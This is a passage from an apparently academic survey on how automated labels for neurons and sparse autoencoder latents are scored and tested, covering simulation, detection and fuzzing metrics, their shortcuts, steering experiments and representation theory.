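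OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that the vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its labels, when a more capable model wrote the labels, and when the labelled neurons came from models with different activation functions. Chen recomputed the scores for 400 of the neurons and found an average correlation of 0.16.

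A phrase may score low because it is wrong, because the simulator is bad at applying it, or because the neuron is polysemantic, so no short phrase would score well. This last possibility was one reason to hope that SAE latents would score better, and researchers soon applied the same procedure to them.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended the method to millions of latents and added two scores that need only a yes or a no for each example. In detection, a scorer model reads the label and a passage, and says whether anything in the passage fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit. Both use balanced accuracy:

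$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\big(\text{share of active examples with the answer yes}+\text{share of silent examples with the answer no}\big)$$

A scorer that guesses gets 0.5 on average.

| Score | What the scorer reads | What it returns | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | A predicted activation for each token | The latent is more active on tokens that fit the label better |
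| Detection | The label and an unmarked passage | Yes or no | The latent is active somewhere in passages that fit the label, and silent in others |
| Fuzzing | The label and a passage with marked tokens | Yes or no | The latent is active on the particular tokens that fit the label |

All three concern when the latent fires, so a label could score perfectly on each and still be wrong about how the latent affects the model's output.

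Balanced accuracy, like other balanced tests, scores vague labels too highly. On the 10,000 snippets, "formal documents" scores 0.95, compared with 0.80 for "legal contracts" and 0.99 for "the word hereby".

Simulation has a similar weakness, even though it uses correlation. Bills and colleagues computed their scores on a mix of top-activating and random sequences, and Oikarinen and colleagues found correlation unreliable on that kind of sample.

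In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to the same GPT-4 labels. They read each label as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the strings that refer to the concept the label names. Even the labels to which the method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. Most people arguably mean something looser by a label, which allows occasional exceptions in the way "dogs bark" does, but this looser reading would not excuse high error rates in the labels that were supposed to be the best.

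### One label, many latents

Each of these scores compares a label with a single latent, so none of them shows whether the label fits other latents just as well. McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses this problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the test for descriptive collision is whether one explanation also fits unrelated features.

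The two Arabic script latents A/1/3399 and A/1/3450, which fire on different pieces of split characters, show how a collision can escape notice. A detection test that compares Arabic passages with random English ones would probably give the label "Arabic script" a high score for both. A fuzzing test might tell them apart if some of the silent examples contained Arabic text with the wrong pieces marked, but random silent examples will rarely contain any Arabic. Someone would then discover the collision only after searching the dictionary for "Arabic script" and switching off the wrong latent.

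### High scores without reading the label

Chen asked whether a rule could do well on these tests using only the way the researchers built them, without the label or the words of the passage.

The main evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a website that stores latents from many SAEs along with automated labels and test results. Chen drew 500 latents of GPT-2 small at random and looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs stored for them. Each active example is a window of 17 tokens, which the pipeline cut around the token with the highest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3 per cent of the windows. The marks nearly always include the middle token in active examples and almost never do in silent ones. A rule that classifies an example as active whenever its middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given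 the labels.

This result depends partly on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks on silent examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule only counts the marks, so it does not depend on their positions. The pipeline puts an average of 3.6 marks on silent examples and 1.9 on active ones, and this rule scores 0.969.

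Chen also derives a limit on what any rule of this kind can achieve. Let P₊ be the distribution of marks on active examples and P₋ the distribution on silent ones. Then

$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If researchers gave silent examples the same pattern of marks as active ones, no rule that read only the marks could beat 0.5 on average. Chen worked out how to build such a test but has not yet built one.

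The problem persists in a different form in the current version of delphi, the code that grew out of the work by Paulo and colleagues. Delphi no longer centres its windows by default, but it marks the same position in every example where the latent is inactive, and a rule that exploits this scores 0.978. It also resets its random seed before drawing examples, so for every latent that Chen examined, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples. A score on those ten is weak evidence of how well the label predicts the latent's behaviour on new text.

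In simulation the problem is which sequences the latent fires in. The correlation r between the real activations and the simulated ones splits into two parts:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{s\,\hat s}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here s is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between sequences, and ŝ is the same share for simulated activations. Within sequences, the correlation between real and simulated activations is r_within, and the correlation between their sequence averages is r_between. The first term rises when the simulator better predicts which words in a sequence activate the feature, and the second rises when it better predicts which sequences do.

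A prediction that is the same for every token in a sequence gets nothing from the first term but can still score as much as √s. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, √s averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. The files list the five strongest sequences first, and simply predicting activity on those five scores 0.227. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it can't have used it, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 doesn't require predicting which tokens within a sequence activate the neuron. Similarly, a simulator that put 5 on every token of every lease and 0 on everything else might score quite well for latent 4,711 without predicting which words in the lease activate it.

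Chen found little sign that the language models relied on the shortcuts. In a subset of the fuzzing runs, each of three models was given 16 examples in which the middle token suggested the wrong answer. Each model accepted nine or ten of the eleven active examples and rejected all five silent ones. Sixteen examples are too few to be conclusive, and the models may still have used the number of marks.

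A cleaner test gives the most direct evidence that labels carry information. Chen cut 64-token windows at random offsets from ordinary web text and used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to simulate 49 latents. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the latents. Of the 0.331, about 0.285 came from variation within sequences and 0.045 from differences between them. With an open model of 8 billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

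Automated labels predict when these latents fire, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activity. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the simulator's errors. Jev's score was higher on Neuronpedia's snippets, at 0.478, though the latents ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73). Those snippets were also shorter and included a larger share of active examples, so Chen does not attribute the whole difference to the shortcut.

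Choosing between two labels for the same latent is even harder. Chen scored 105 labels for the 49 latents, and the best label differed between two halves of the same set of examples in a quarter to a third of cases. Ten short windows per latent are evidently too few to show which of two plausible labels is better.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some researchers now train models to write labels, using existing labels as the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave a language model the directions of latents from its own layers and trained it to produce the matching Neuronpedia labels. They then tested it on 1,550 other latents. A second model rated how similar each new label was to Neuronpedia's, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

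The researchers then had a person examine 100 labels that had received a 0 to find out why. In 43.5 per cent of cases, the Neuronpedia label described the latent's examples partly or entirely wrongly. In 27 per cent, the trained model had made a real mistake. Another 18 per cent involved latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, which leaves too few examples to characterise them. In 11 per cent, the judge had wrongly rejected an acceptable label.

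One of the latents fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described technical terms for computational or algorithmic processes. The trained model correctly described phrases that mark a comparison or contrast, but its description scored 0.

The figure of 43.5 per cent poor labels applies only to the sample of total disagreements, not to Neuronpedia as a whole. The sample will contain a higher share of bad labels because a bad reference label makes disagreement more likely. The audit would also miss any label that the trained model had learned to get wrong in the same way as Neuronpedia, since the judge would mark it as a match.

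A comparison that does not assume the Neuronpedia labels are correct supports the same conclusion. When tested with a simulator, labels from a model trained on the Neuronpedia labels did at least as well as the Neuronpedia labels themselves, with an average correlation of 0.451 compared with 0.433. The difference is small, and the team had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may share some of their faults.

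The judge is also imperfect. When a person and the judge each compared 100 pairs of labels, they made the same choice in 64 and opposite choices in 3. In most of the other 33, one of them presumably rated the pair a tie while the other chose a label.

### Starting from human concepts

Researchers can also start with concepts that people have already attached to texts or images and look for latents that match. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) proposes doing this with a text dataset in which each passage may have several labels. For each latent, the method computes the share of a passage's tokens on which the latent is active. If latent 4,711 fires on 6 of the 200 tokens in a lease, its value for that lease is 0.03. The method predicts the dataset's labels from this value alone and compares the predictions with the real labels. Its weakness is that it can only return labels already in the dataset. If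 the dataset sorts passages by subject, latent 4,711 might get the label "law", but it can't get "the word hereby".

For images, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a body part. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off for each photograph, and matched each attribute with the latent that had the highest F1. Because several latents may share a concept, they also tried groups of up to three, counting a group as on if any member was. The groups matched the attributes better than single latents did, but still scored well below classifiers trained directly on the image model's activations, so the latents had captured only part of the available information.

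A match of this kind may be a coincidence of the collection. If birds with spotted breasts usually appear among reeds, a latent for reeds will match "spotted breast". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a solid breast to a spotted one. Their score is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

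where Δ_add is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem the average change in those matched to the removed one. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" latents switch on 60 times and off 10 times, while the "solid" latents switch off 45 times and on 5 times. Then Δ_add is 0.5, Δ_rem is −0.4, and the score is 0.9 out of a possible 2.

On the bird photographs, SAEs whose latents matched the annotations well generally responded better to the edits too. In one type of SAE, however, the matches kept improving as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the edits removed whole objects, better matching mostly did not go with a better response. So a label that fits a latent's behaviour in one collection of pictures may fail when someone changes only the labelled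 attribute.

Klotz and colleagues tested latents of image models against annotations. They did not write phrases for the latents, but the same test could work for language. Someone could delete "hereby" from fifty leases, change nothing else, and check whether latent 4,711 stops activating.

### What newer methods gain

Several recent methods let the labeller run experiments. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some systems in which an agent tests its own explanation and others that revise an explanation when they find counterexamples. These methods address the main weakness of reading the top twenty passages, because the program has to look for evidence against its first guess.

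*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for neurons in image models. Its program starts with a list of ten familiar categories, each scored by the neuron's average activation on pictures of it. A language model uses the list to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the program scores the concept the same way and adds it to the list. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a final, broader concept based on the best three, and the program keeps whichever concept has scored highest. In one case, the first guess was "pool table", but the neuron responded more strongly to "weightlifting", and the final proposal was "physical exercise".

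LINE's results look impressive on its main test, which uses artificial pictures of the labelled concept. The AUC measures how often such a picture activates the neuron more than a control picture does, and chance is 0.5. LINE averaged 0.95 over six networks. On one of them it scored 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier method. About a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from the fixed vocabularies that earlier methods choose from.

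However, this test measures only whether the neuron fires when the concept is present, so a neuron that responds to all kinds of sport would do well with the label "weightlifting". A second test compares the neuron's activation on each image with another model's score for how well the image fits the label. On this test, LINE's average correlations were only between about 0.03 and 0.08, and an older method called Describe-and-Dissect did better on the two networks trained to recognise places. LINE's advantage on the first test may come partly from how it chooses labels, since both the test and the method reward high activation on generated pictures.

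Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, dispense with examples altogether. They add the latent's decoder column to the activations of a language model while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

In this formula, h is the activation on one token of the request, v̂ is the decoder column scaled to length one, n̄ is the average length of the activations at that point, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers are then trained to answer with the latent's Neuronpedia label, using only labels that a judge model had approved as specific and well supported.

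After training on 48,000 latents, their largest model gave labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3 per cent of test latents whose labels met the same standard. On two sets with a stricter standard, agreement was 56.1 per cent and, for latents near the start of the dictionary, 80.5 per cent. Before training, it was at most 2.5 per cent. The trained model also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5 and 65.9 per cent. Labelling a new dictionary this way takes much less computation, because nobody has to run the model over a large collection of text again.

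Meng and colleagues say that agreement with a reference label does not establish that a label is correct. The reference labels were themselves based on the strongest examples. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new method's is "forever". The latent's strongest activations are always on the word "forever", so the new label seems better, but an agreement score can't reflect that. The filtering also removed latents with no clear pattern or no good label, so the figures don't show how well the method would work on the rest of the dictionary.

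### Do people write better labels than programs?

There is little evidence on how human and automated labels compare. Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write and evaluate explanations, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than the humans', according to the announcement that AI Singapore reposted. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison was on neurons, which are often harder to describe than latents. The result therefore doesn't show how a current model would compare with a person at labeling latent 4,711.

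Bricken and colleagues published short human labels beside some of their automated labels for SAE latents. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the latents that are active on the word "growing" in one passage, and finds that the human label for one of them misses some of the subtlety of what the latent fires on. But this judgement uses the automated label as the standard, and that label may be wrong. A longer phrase will usually seem subtler than a short one, regardless of which fits the latent better.

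The audit by Li and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because a person found many faults in automated labels but nobody wrote human labels for the same latents and scored both on new text. A fair comparison would give the person and the program the same examples and the same amount of space, then test both labels on passages where their predictions differ. Latent 3,663 from Bricken and colleagues has the human label "Physical/human-body-related verbs" and an automated label about "words describing physical actions and states involving force or effort". The two labels give the same prediction on most passages about lifting and pushing. Finding out which is better would require running the model on sentences where they differ, such as "she blinked" and "the engine strained".

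## Do labels describe what a feature does inside the model?

Scores based on activation don't measure how a latent affects the model's output. The latent's encoder row determines when it fires, but later layers respond to the direction in its decoder column. Someone could use the label "the word hereby" to predict almost every activation of a latent and still not know whether increasing its activation makes the model write "hereby", a signature line or nothing unusual.

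*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the model's output towards war. The feature seems to promote "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the passages that activate it would mention business and leave out war.

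Earlier work had found signs of this problem. Huang's team found high error rates in the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons and, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, also found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in those labels. Paulo's team found that several activation scores correlated negatively with a score based on interventions, so latents whose labels did well on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other.

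### Labels from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a latent by its effect. The cheaper one, VocabProj, uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. VocabProj applies this step directly to the latent's decoder column v:

$$w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector as the model would rescale its final activation. Multiplying the rescaled vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, gives w, which has one number for each token. An explainer model takes as input the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and generates a label. If the top tokens for latent 4,711 were "agrees", "undertakes" and "declares", the label might be "verbs of commitment".

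VocabProj skips the layers between the latent and the output, and its labels are worse for latents in early layers. The other method, TokenChange, runs those layers. It gives the model 32 random passages, sets the latent to a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. The explainer then reads the tokens that changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these labels with ordinary ones. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the latent's average peak activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplify the latent while the model continues openings such as "I think", then do the same with two other latents chosen at random. A judge model reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts it fits, so guessing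 succeeds a third of the time.

In tests of SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2, a Google language model, labels based on activating passages passed the output test for 49.2 per cent of latents, compared with 56.5 per cent for VocabProj and 54.9 per cent for TokenChange. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its results. If the judge guessed at random whenever a label didn't help, the labels based on activating passages helped for only about 24 per cent of latents, and the VocabProj labels for about 35 per cent. Some failures may be due to weak or garbled steering rather than a bad label.

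The order was reversed on the input test, where labels that combined the two output methods passed for 53.1 per cent of the same latents, 3.5 points less than labels based on activating passages. Labels passed for 66.9 per cent when the explainer saw both the activating passages and the VocabProj tokens. Across Gemma-2's SAEs, combining all three methods improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent on both tests. Part of the gain on the input test may come from length, because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the latent.

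Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the labels of 100 latents by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The label from activating passages and the label from VocabProj were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other label. For another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. For one latent, the label from activating passages was "references to political events and milestones", while the VocabProj label was concepts of time such as days, weeks and months. Evidently, different descriptions of the same latent can pass these tests.

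Output-based labels have an advantage for "dead" latents, which never fire on the researchers' text and so have no activating passages to read. The researchers built 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such latents, using the output-based labels and tokens. Among latents from the residual stream, 62 per cent fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1 per cent of those from the MLPs, the blocks within each layer that process one token at a time. With 1,600 attempts per latent, some may have fired by chance, and a comparison with random tokens would show how many.

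For simplicity, the team did not distinguish between concepts that a latent promotes and concepts that it suppresses. The label "war" could therefore belong to a latent that makes the model less likely to mention war. Anyone using the label to steer the model would need to know whether the latent promotes or suppresses the concept.

### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) also used steering to check published labels. It used a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the labels from text that activated the latents.

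Some labels matched their features' behavior well. One latent in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fires on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A latent in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff". It fires on "coffeeshop" and "coffin" because the model splits both words into pieces that start with "coff". It does not fire on the word "coffee" in a passage about a barista, where "coffee" is a single token. When given a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model wrote "coffin" without steering and "casket" with the latent turned down.

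Turning the same latent up far enough makes the model say that its favourite drink is coffee and praise the smell and taste. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the label "references to coffee" was right. But the prompt is about drinks, which makes coffee the obvious word beginning with "coff", so the result cannot distinguish a latent for coffee from a latent for those four letters. A steering test needs a prompt for which the rival labels predict different outputs, such as the funeral sentence.

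Two other latents, in layers 6 and 19, also have exactly the label "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered all three with the prompt "My favorite drink is":

| Steering coefficient | Latent in layer 6 | Latent in layer 19 | Latent in layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A margarita, then a mention of coffee | A margarita | A margarita |
| 5 | Mostly the word "coffee", repeated | Fluent text about coffee | A margarita |
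| 10 | Mostly the word "coffee", repeated | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments | Lists of shops, beans and breaks | Fluent text about coffee |

The label does not indicate these differences. Some of them may only be a matter of scale, though scale does not explain the coffins. The coffee latents' activations are larger in later layers, so the same coefficient is probably a smaller change, relative to typical activations, in layer 29 than in layer 6.

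These examples were selected, so they do not show what share of labels is wrong. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on labels where safety is at stake. That is reasonable for failures like the coffins, but some of their other examples are weaker. When they turned up a latent for tennis slightly, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at a higher setting. They treat soccer as an unexplained detour. But the model's output is partly random, so any small disturbance might have replaced baseball with another sport. Testing whether the tennis latent makes soccer more likely would require many continuations at each setting.

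### Why activity leaves the effect open

Better activation scores would not be enough to fix the failures described so far, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains. The paper studies the scores researchers use to find latents connected with a behaviour, such as the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of a certain answer.

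Suppose that a model has two internal numbers that are equal on every ordinary prompt, and that its output is simply the second number. If we plot the output against the first number on those prompts, we get a straight line with a slope of 1. But if we raise the first number and leave the second alone, the output doesn't change. Another model might output only the first number, and its record on ordinary prompts would be the same, so we couldn't distinguish the two models using any score calculated from that record.

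Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an intervention moves the activation, on average, in a direction in which ordinary prompts do not vary it, the record is compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The only way round this is to assume something more about how the model responds, or to look inside it. With access to the weights, researchers can calculate the effect of a small change directly:

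$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

In this formula, H is the activation, Δ(H) is the change the researcher makes to it, and F(H) is the output, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient ∇F(H) measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Calculating the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

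The team tested this calculation on four models, with tasks including capitals, languages and arithmetic. When switching off a single latent changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the latent's activity at the last token, was right in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored this low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the selected latents had a real effect where the probe predicted almost no effect, usually because they never fired at the last token.

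In one example, Gemma-2 assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent ranked first for this task by a discovery score barely changed that probability. Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

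The gradient also has limits, because it describes small changes. For most latents, its prediction was off by more than half the size of the real effect when the latent was steered at five times its highest observed activation. The effects of strong steering therefore have to be measured directly.

Guo and colleagues tested scores for choosing latents, not labels, but the argument also applies to detection, fuzzing and simulation. However well the label "the word hereby" scores on these tests, the results cannot show what happens when someone switches off latent 4,711.

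### From Dallas to Sacramento

Interventions can also support a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model first works out the state and then its capital. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

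This is better evidence than the coffee text because the label was part of a more specific prediction. If the features only promoted the names of states, the swap should have made the model say "California". We would expect "Sacramento" if later layers look up the capital of whichever state they are given. If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would probably have produced a different answer.

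A result from one prompt could have other explanations. For example, the California feature might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Researchers could check by asking for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas and making the same swap. If the feature stands for the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

Šekrst and Geld add that the features belong to a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, although the new answer came from Claude itself. They also point out that this kind of analysis takes a lot of human work for every prompt, so most labels haven't been tested in a comparable way.

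### Changing the latent and nothing else

An intervention is evidence about latent 4,711 only if the change in the output comes from that latent. SAEs make this harder because they rebuild activations imperfectly. If researchers switch off the latent and then replace the model's activation with the SAE's edited version, they also delete everything that the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this:

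$$h'=h+D(z'-z)$$

Here h is the original activation, D is the matrix of decoder columns, and z and z′ contain the latents' values before and after the edit. If only latent 4,711 changes, from 7.2 to 0, the formula subtracts 7.2 times its decoder column from h.

Suppose that h is (3, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.8, 4.1), so the error is (0.2, −0.1). One of the active latents has the value 2 and the decoder column (1, 0). If we switch it off and use the SAE's version, we get (0.8, 4.1). If we use the formula, we get (1, 4), which still contains the error. Even if we change no latents, using the SAE's version moves the activation from (3, 4) to (2.8, 4.1), which might change the output, while the formula leaves the activation at (3, 4).

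The formula therefore controls for damage from reconstruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the edited activation resembles one the model normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend further checks. For latent 4,711, researchers could make a change of the same size in another direction to see whether any disturbance has the same effect. They could set the latent to values it takes on real text instead of extreme ones. They could also measure what else changes, since an edit that stops the model from writing contracts might also stop it from writing letters.

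### An edit can take the wrong route

Even a clean edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The small model based on work by Makelov and others was an example. Its output is the sum of the second and third of its three numbers, which are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Copying other parts of A into B shows why the edit along (1, 1, 0) was misleading:

| What the researcher copies | B's numbers afterwards | Output |
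|---|---|---|
| The first number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the first or second number alone does not change the output. The direction (1, 1, 0) combines them, so the edit uses the difference in the first number to increase the second. The model normally uses the third number to produce its output.

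Suppose we label the direction (1, 1, 0) "input A". The direction is active on A and inactive on B, so the label passes a test of when the direction fires. Adding the direction to B makes the model answer as it does for A, so the label also passes a test of the direction's effect. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses this direction to tell A from B. Keeping the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake, because the edit only adds a multiple of one direction. The edit does change the second number to 1, a value it never has on either input, but such a sign would be much harder to spot in a real model with thousands of numbers.

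Interventions can also fail to reveal a latent's role. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model may have redundant pathways, so removing a latent it normally uses may change nothing. For example, if another latent also responds to "hereby", switching off latent 4,711 may have no visible effect.

This objection also applies to the Dallas result, since the California feature might have produced "Sacramento" by an unusual route. But in Makelov's example the output is a single number, so any change in the right direction looks like success. Claude could have answered with thousands of different words, so an edit is less likely to produce the correct capital of the new state by a route that had nothing to do with states.

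### When does the model itself represent contracts?

Harding's three conditions for saying that the model uses latent 4,711 to represent contracts were information, use and possible misrepresentation. Activation scores are evidence of information, and interventions are evidence of use, provided that the edit works through the model's normal route. But Harding ties the conditions to a particular task, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this makes explanations less general. A map of Toronto helps to explain how a person gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two places in the city. If we attribute the representation only relative to one journey, it cannot explain the others. Similarly, the label "Texas" doesn't mention capitals, so a reader would expect the feature to matter when the model answers questions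 about Texan cities, laws or weather.

Yetman's own account does not refer to a task. He holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information to produce robust behaviour related to it, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the conditions do not disrupt it. He says these requirements are sufficient for representation but leaves open whether they are necessary.

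Yetman seems right about what a label such as "Texas" ought to mean, and his version is closer to what readers will take it to mean. But researchers can only run experiments on particular tasks, and the Dallas experiment supports the label for one of them, so Harding's version describes the existing evidence better. The question about the largest city would help to supply the missing evidence, because it tests the same feature on a new task.

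Yetman also rejects the condition about misrepresentation, which is partly motivated by the idea that representing correctly should explain success and misrepresenting should explain failure. He replies that success and failure also depend on how a system uses a representation. A traveller who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right.

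That reply counters the motivation, but the condition also matters for deciding which label is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". In those data, the labels "doctor" and "male" predict the neuron's activity and its effect equally well. But "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, which might be a harmful bias, while "male" would not. To tell which label is right, researchers need sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

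Suppose they find such a sentence, about a female doctor, and the neuron fires. Either the neuron represents doctors and is correct, or it represents men and misrepresents her as one. Information and use alone don't settle which. Similarly, if latent 4,711 fires on the rules of chess, "legal contracts" might be a bad label for a latent that correctly represents numbered provisions, or a good label for a latent that misrepresents the rules as a contract. The model's next output could help to decide. If it continues the rules with a governing-law clause and a space for signatures, the mistake is more likely to be in the model than in the label.

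## What if the labelled feature is not a real part of the model?

Latent 4,711 belongs to a dictionary that researchers trained separately from the language model. Every test so far has treated the latent as part of the model, but the model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. "The word hereby" could be an almost perfect label for the latent and still not describe any unit of the model. The label would then resemble the chemists' model of phlogiston, which was detailed and useful for some predictions even though phlogiston does not exist.

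### Representations without targets

Callender and Cohen count the phlogiston model as a representation because the chemists who built it could think about phlogiston, although it doesn't exist. How people can think about things that don't exist is a question for a theory of mental representation. Suárez's two conditions also seem to allow models of things that don't exist. The phlogiston model led informed chemists to think of phlogiston, and they could draw specific conclusions from it, for example that a candle under a glass jar will go out once the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. They were right that the candle goes out, even though the theory behind the prediction was false.

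The DEKI account is stricter because its first condition is denotation, and nobody can denote a substance that doesn't exist. Frigg and Nguyen can still call the phlogiston model a phlogiston-representation, just as Goodman calls a picture of a unicorn a unicorn-picture, but it doesn't represent any target. Likewise, "the model's contracts feature" has no target if the language model has no unit for contracts. The phrase is still meaningful on all three accounts, so a label can be clear and informative without having a target.

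### The dictionary entry and the model's own unit

A feature's label can refer to a dictionary entry or to something the model itself uses. The entry certainly exists, since anyone with the dictionary can look up row 4,711 of the encoder and column 4,711 of the decoder. That is enough for someone who says "switch off the legal-contracts latent", but "the model has a feature for legal contracts" is a claim about the model, which may not use any such feature, in which case the label refers to nothing.

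To be a real part of the model in an interesting sense, the decoder column must play a role in the model's computation that neighbouring directions don't, for instance because later layers respond to it in particular. Being a direction in the model's activation space isn't enough, because that space also contains infinitely many directions that nobody would think of labelling.

In a middle case, the label misdescribes something real. Joseph Priestley called a gas he had collected "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it had lost its phlogiston. Nothing fits that description, but the gas was oxygen. A label could likewise be based on a mistaken view of the model's units, for example if the SAE has merged two real units into one feature.

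### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

We can check whether good scores require learned features by running the same procedure on a network that has none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random network: the models before training, models with their weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size, and models with random weights everywhere except in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 latents and then did the fuzzing test.

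In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The random networks scored lower in the smallest model, and earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a single-layer network. The overlap therefore occurs in the larger models that people most want to understand.

The text probably explains the scores. Even a random network gives a token the same starting vector every time, so its activations still carry information about which word it is reading. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. One latent from a fully random network fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer wrongly described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but "the word Stark" would have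 been a good label.

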